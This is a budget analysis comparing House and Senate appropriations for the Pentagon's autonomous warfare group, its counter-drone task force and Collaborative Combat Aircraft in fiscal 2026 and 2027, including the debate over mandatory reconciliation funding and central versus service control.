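For fiscal 2027 the House committee gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's central body for autonomous systems, the $1 billion in discretionary funding that the administration requested. The Senate draft adds $3 billion for DAWG's work and spreads it across the military services. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in total, nearly all of it in mandatory funding.

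### From Replicator to DAWG

DAWG's predecessor was Replicator, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She wanted the military to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The House committee had finished its fiscal 2024 defense bill in June and the Senate committee in July, so neither bill could have included money for Replicator by name. Its first-year money had to come from other programs or be added in the final negotiations.

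Ken Calvert's House panel had already proposed something similar in its hedge portfolio. We did not trace what each committee proposed for Replicator in fiscal 2024 and 2025, what it said about the Pentagon's disclosures, or what Congress enacted, so our dollar comparison starts with fiscal 2026.

According to Puresource News, an anonymous site and a weak source, the Pentagon folded Replicator into DAWG in late 2025 after criticism in Congress of slow progress. The site puts DAWG's fiscal 2026 funding at $225.9 million. If that figure is right, the fiscal 2027 request was about 240 times as large.

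### Fiscal 2026: defenses against drones

The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Where Senate Appropriators are Steering Defense Dollars* reported that the Senate committee's fiscal 2026 report added $217 million above the request for defenses against drones. The money was for fixed, vehicle-mounted and hand-carried systems, and for newer technology such as AI-enabled targeting and lasers. The committee said earlier funding had not been enough for the regional commands to keep up with the threat. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel OKs $852B FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* lists $216 million for "drone and counter-drone" technology, which is probably the same addition.

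The Senate panel also wanted the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine. It added $800 million for military aid to Ukraine, for which the administration had requested nothing, arguing in part that Ukraine's forces know more about drone warfare than almost anyone.

The only House addition we can identify came on the floor on July 16, when the House agreed to add $10 million in Navy research money to certify "attritable" autonomous underwater vehicles, meaning ones cheap enough to lose (Congressional Record, 2025). We did not compare the drone lines in House Report 119-162.

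Nor could we confirm whether the Senate's $217 million or the House's $10 million survived.

### The demand for a JIATF-401 spending plan

Both panels wanted to see where the counter-drone money was going. The Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which coordinates defenses against small drones, on August 27, 2025. Both committees had already written their fiscal 2026 reports, so the negotiators wrote the first instructions on the task force.

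Their joint statement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, supports the task force but says that a joint activity of this kind needs closer oversight. It gave the Secretary of the Army 30 days from enactment to hand over the directives and guidance that set up the task force, and 60 days to submit a full spending plan. The plan had to cover:

- money from fiscal 2025 and 2026, including the 2025 reconciliation law;
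- every funding source, with planned spending by appropriation and budget line;
- the staff the task force needed and where they would come from.

The Army also had to explain how it would consolidate the Pentagon's other efforts against small drones and send a similar document with the fiscal 2027 budget request.

A task force like this can draw on several services' research, procurement and operating accounts, so no single budget line shows its cost. Without the plan, the subcommittees could have funded the same interceptor twice or unknowingly cut a line the task force depended on.

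The 60 days ended on April 4, 2026, about two months before the House panel wrote its fiscal 2027 bill. We do not know whether the Army met the deadline.

### The $54.6 billion request

For fiscal 2027, the Congressional Research Service lists a DAWG request of $53.6 billion in mandatory funding and $1 billion in discretionary funding. The two subcommittees therefore had only the discretionary part, less than 2 percent of the request, to consider. A related program, the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", had a $29.5 billion request with no discretionary funding.

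Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion, which the Pentagon also calls its Drone Dominance initiative:

| Purpose | Request, fiscal 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defenses against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (systems that work together) | 4.5 |
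| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of this funding would buy drones and other unmanned systems. More than a quarter would go toward stopping enemy unmanned systems, which overlaps with the work of JIATF-401.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference in October 2026 that he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. He was most likely rounding the $53.6 billion, since the Congressional Research Service lists that money as mandatory. Oliverio treats the two figures as separate, but adding them would probably count the same money twice.

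### What each chamber proposed for fiscal 2027

All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Program, fiscal 2027 | Mandatory request | Discretionary request | House mark | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 53.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 "additional" |
| JIATF-401 | not found | not found | 1.4 | 2.0 "additional" |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | none listed | 2.58 | 2.54 | not found |

The House amounts for DAWG and JIATF-401 appeared in the subcommittee's bill in early June, and MeriTalk reported the same figures after the full committee's vote.

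The Senate amounts are harder to interpret. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes the $3 billion in its summary as "additional discretionary funding" meant to build more drone work into the base budget. "Additional" could simply mean new, but the description suggests that the money comes on top of the $1 billion already requested, which would bring funding for DAWG's work to $4 billion.

The committee presents the $3 billion and the $2 billion as part of a $6.2 billion total for drone and counter-drone systems. That total can't include all the drone money in the bill, because the requests for just two uncrewed aircraft, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker, come to $4.3 billion. It looks more like the sum of selected items, most of them increases, but only the Senate's line-by-line tables could confirm this.

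On either reading, the Senate panel would give DAWG's work three or four times as much as the House would, and JIATF-401 at least $600 million more.

The Senate summary does not itemize the remaining $1.2 billion of the $6.2 billion. Elsewhere it lists increases of $150 million for the Army and $70 million for the Navy to buy more Coyotes, small drones that intercept other drones. These increases may be part of the $1.2 billion. The readiness budget includes a further $500 million for passive defenses against drones at military installations, which the committee had urged the Pentagon to pursue the year before.

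### One central office or the military services?

In the research and development part of its bill, the House committee lists DAWG and JIATF-401 among the Pentagon's central innovation offices. The Senate draft covers purchases as well as research and puts the money in the services' own accounts. The Senate committee says it did this so that adapting to drones "remains a Joint Force priority".

A central office can test competing designs once for all the services and make sure that drones from different companies can share data. Sharing data matters most for collaborative autonomy, which is of little use if Army and Navy systems can't communicate. The office can also buy things that no service would put ahead of its own ships or aircraft.

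But, as with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a central office's first purchase of drones may not lead to more if the services have no money of their own to keep the drones in use.

Both panels recognized these risks in the fiscal 2026 joint statement, in a passage on how the Pentagon decides which weapons the whole force needs. They asked for a briefing on whether the services might neglect joint solutions in favor of their own, a concern that supports the House's approach to DAWG. The briefing was also to cover whether decisions from the top might stifle ideas from below, which supports the Senate's approach.

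The Senate summary leaves out who would choose what to buy. If DAWG decides how to spend the $3 billion in the services' accounts, it keeps much of its influence. If the services decide, the money is an ordinary increase in their drone budgets under DAWG's name.

The division would also be hard to change during the year. If the Army's share went to a drone that failed its tests while the Navy had one that worked, the usual transfer limits would apply to moving money between them. In fiscal 2026 the Army asked Congress to raise the $15 million threshold to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research, and the negotiators refused. A central fund avoids some of this unless Congress divides it into named items, as it did with most of DIU's increase.

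The House panel doesn't always prefer a central office. Its $836 million for cheap munitions from new suppliers goes entirely through the services: $355 million for Air Force missiles, $325 million for low-cost Army hypersonic weapons, and $156 million for low-cost Navy hypersonic weapons. The Senate draft has $1.9 billion for a similar but not identical set of weapons. The dispute over central control is mostly about autonomy, where the Pentagon has a central body and the services are still working out what they want.

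The Pentagon is moving toward more central control. In September 2026, after the House committee had finished its bill, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted for a policy bill that would create a combatant command for autonomous systems, as Breaking Defense reported in *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), but that bill provides no money. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the Pentagon expects start-up funding for Hegseth's command to come from a reconciliation bill that may never pass.

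### Annual money or one-time money?

The Pentagon's main argument for mandatory money is that it needs a sudden, large increase. Jules Hurst, then its acting comptroller, said in April that the department had used the mandatory request for "one-time" increases and for more flexibility over when to commit the money. Hegseth made a similar case in October, saying the military would handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems (drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target) this year and millions in later years.

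*Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would trade away some expensive traditional weapons to protect low-cost autonomous ones. It would still buy fewer of the new systems and buy them more slowly.

Calvert had already told Air Force officials at an April hearing to put priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental", a separate request for urgent costs. A senior Republican aide told Defense Daily that Senate appropriators had the same worry, particularly about drone production (*Senate Appropriators Concerned With DoD's Reconciliation Plan For Top FY '27 Priorities*). After Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins said in June that they doubted the bill could pass, President Trump criticized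 McConnell and called on Republicans to pass it immediately.

Michael's answer supports Calvert's argument. If the Pentagon would give up other weapons to keep drones, it could have put the drones in the base budget and requested the other weapons in the reconciliation bill.

One-time money suits some of the plan, such as a new factory or a first stockpile. But drones become outdated quickly, especially their software, and a military that uses them up in large numbers has to keep buying more. One-time money is also an odd fit for the $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, since people need to be paid every year.

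Appropriators also have reasons to dislike mandatory money. The armed services committees, not the appropriators, write the defense part of a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law funded some broad purposes without the usual statement linking each amount to a budget line. A second law like it would take most decisions about DAWG away from the two subcommittees.

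McConnell's panel prefers annual money, but it has replaced some of the administration's mandatory requests more fully than others. The administration requested about $43.4 billion in mandatory money to start multiyear munitions contracts, and the Senate draft provides $40.6 billion in discretionary money for new contracts of that kind. For Golden Dome, the draft provides $9.4 billion toward work in the mandatory request, a little over half of the $17.5 billion listed there for the program. For DAWG, it provides $3 billion, less than 6 percent of the mandatory request.

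When the Senate panel had to choose, it put missiles well ahead of drones, perhaps with good reason. The missiles have established designs and factories, and the committee warned in its fiscal 2027 statement against long contracts for weapons whose designs are not mature. A small office might also struggle to spend $50 billion well. But if no reconciliation law passes, neither chamber's bill would come close to paying for Hegseth's millions of drones.

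### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to fly with piloted fighters. Unlike DAWG's drones, they have a military service in charge and ordinary budget lines. The Congressional Research Service lists a $2.58 billion discretionary request for fiscal 2027 and no mandatory request.

The House Appropriations Committee provided $2.54 billion, less than 2 percent below the $2.58 billion request. Its summary lists $977 million for procurement, which leaves roughly $1.6 billion for development. In their policy bills, the House Armed Services Committee supported $2.44 billion and the Senate Armed Services Committee supported the full request. We found no Senate appropriations mark, so we can't say whether the two subcommittees differ. The figures from the other three committees are within about 6 percent of one another.

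The House committee was less consistent on the Navy's uncrewed vessels. It proposed $280 million for surface vessels, about a quarter less than the discretionary request of $380 million, but proposed slightly more than requested for undersea vehicles.

If the reconciliation bill fails, Collaborative Combat Aircraft would have much less funding at risk than DAWG, because their whole request is in the annual bill. The aircraft could still lose money if the Pentagon cuts expensive programs to pay for cheap drones, as Michael suggested. He did not say whether he considers an uncrewed fighter a traditional weapon or an autonomous one.

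### Limits on autonomous weapons

A spending bill can restrict a weapon by barring the Pentagon from spending the bill's money on it, or by withholding the money until a condition is met. Congress used the first method in the fiscal 2026 act to stop the Pentagon from abolishing its budget liaison offices. It could use either method to require human control over the decision to fire.

We do not know whether either fiscal 2027 bill sets such a limit. The House committee's summary and the drone section of the Senate summary list none, but summaries leave out most provisions, and we did not check the full text of the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9495* (2026) or the Senate draft.

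Republicans in the House committee defeated every amendment that Democrats offered, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt 'War Department' renaming* (2026), so any Democratic proposal for such a limit there would have failed. The defeated amendments included the amendment that Republicans said would have stifled AI innovation, but we do not know whether it concerned weapons.

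The only funding limit we found is in Section 837 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's policy bill. It would restrict DAWG's funds, along with the Defense Secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier defense policy laws required. The limit is unrelated to human control.
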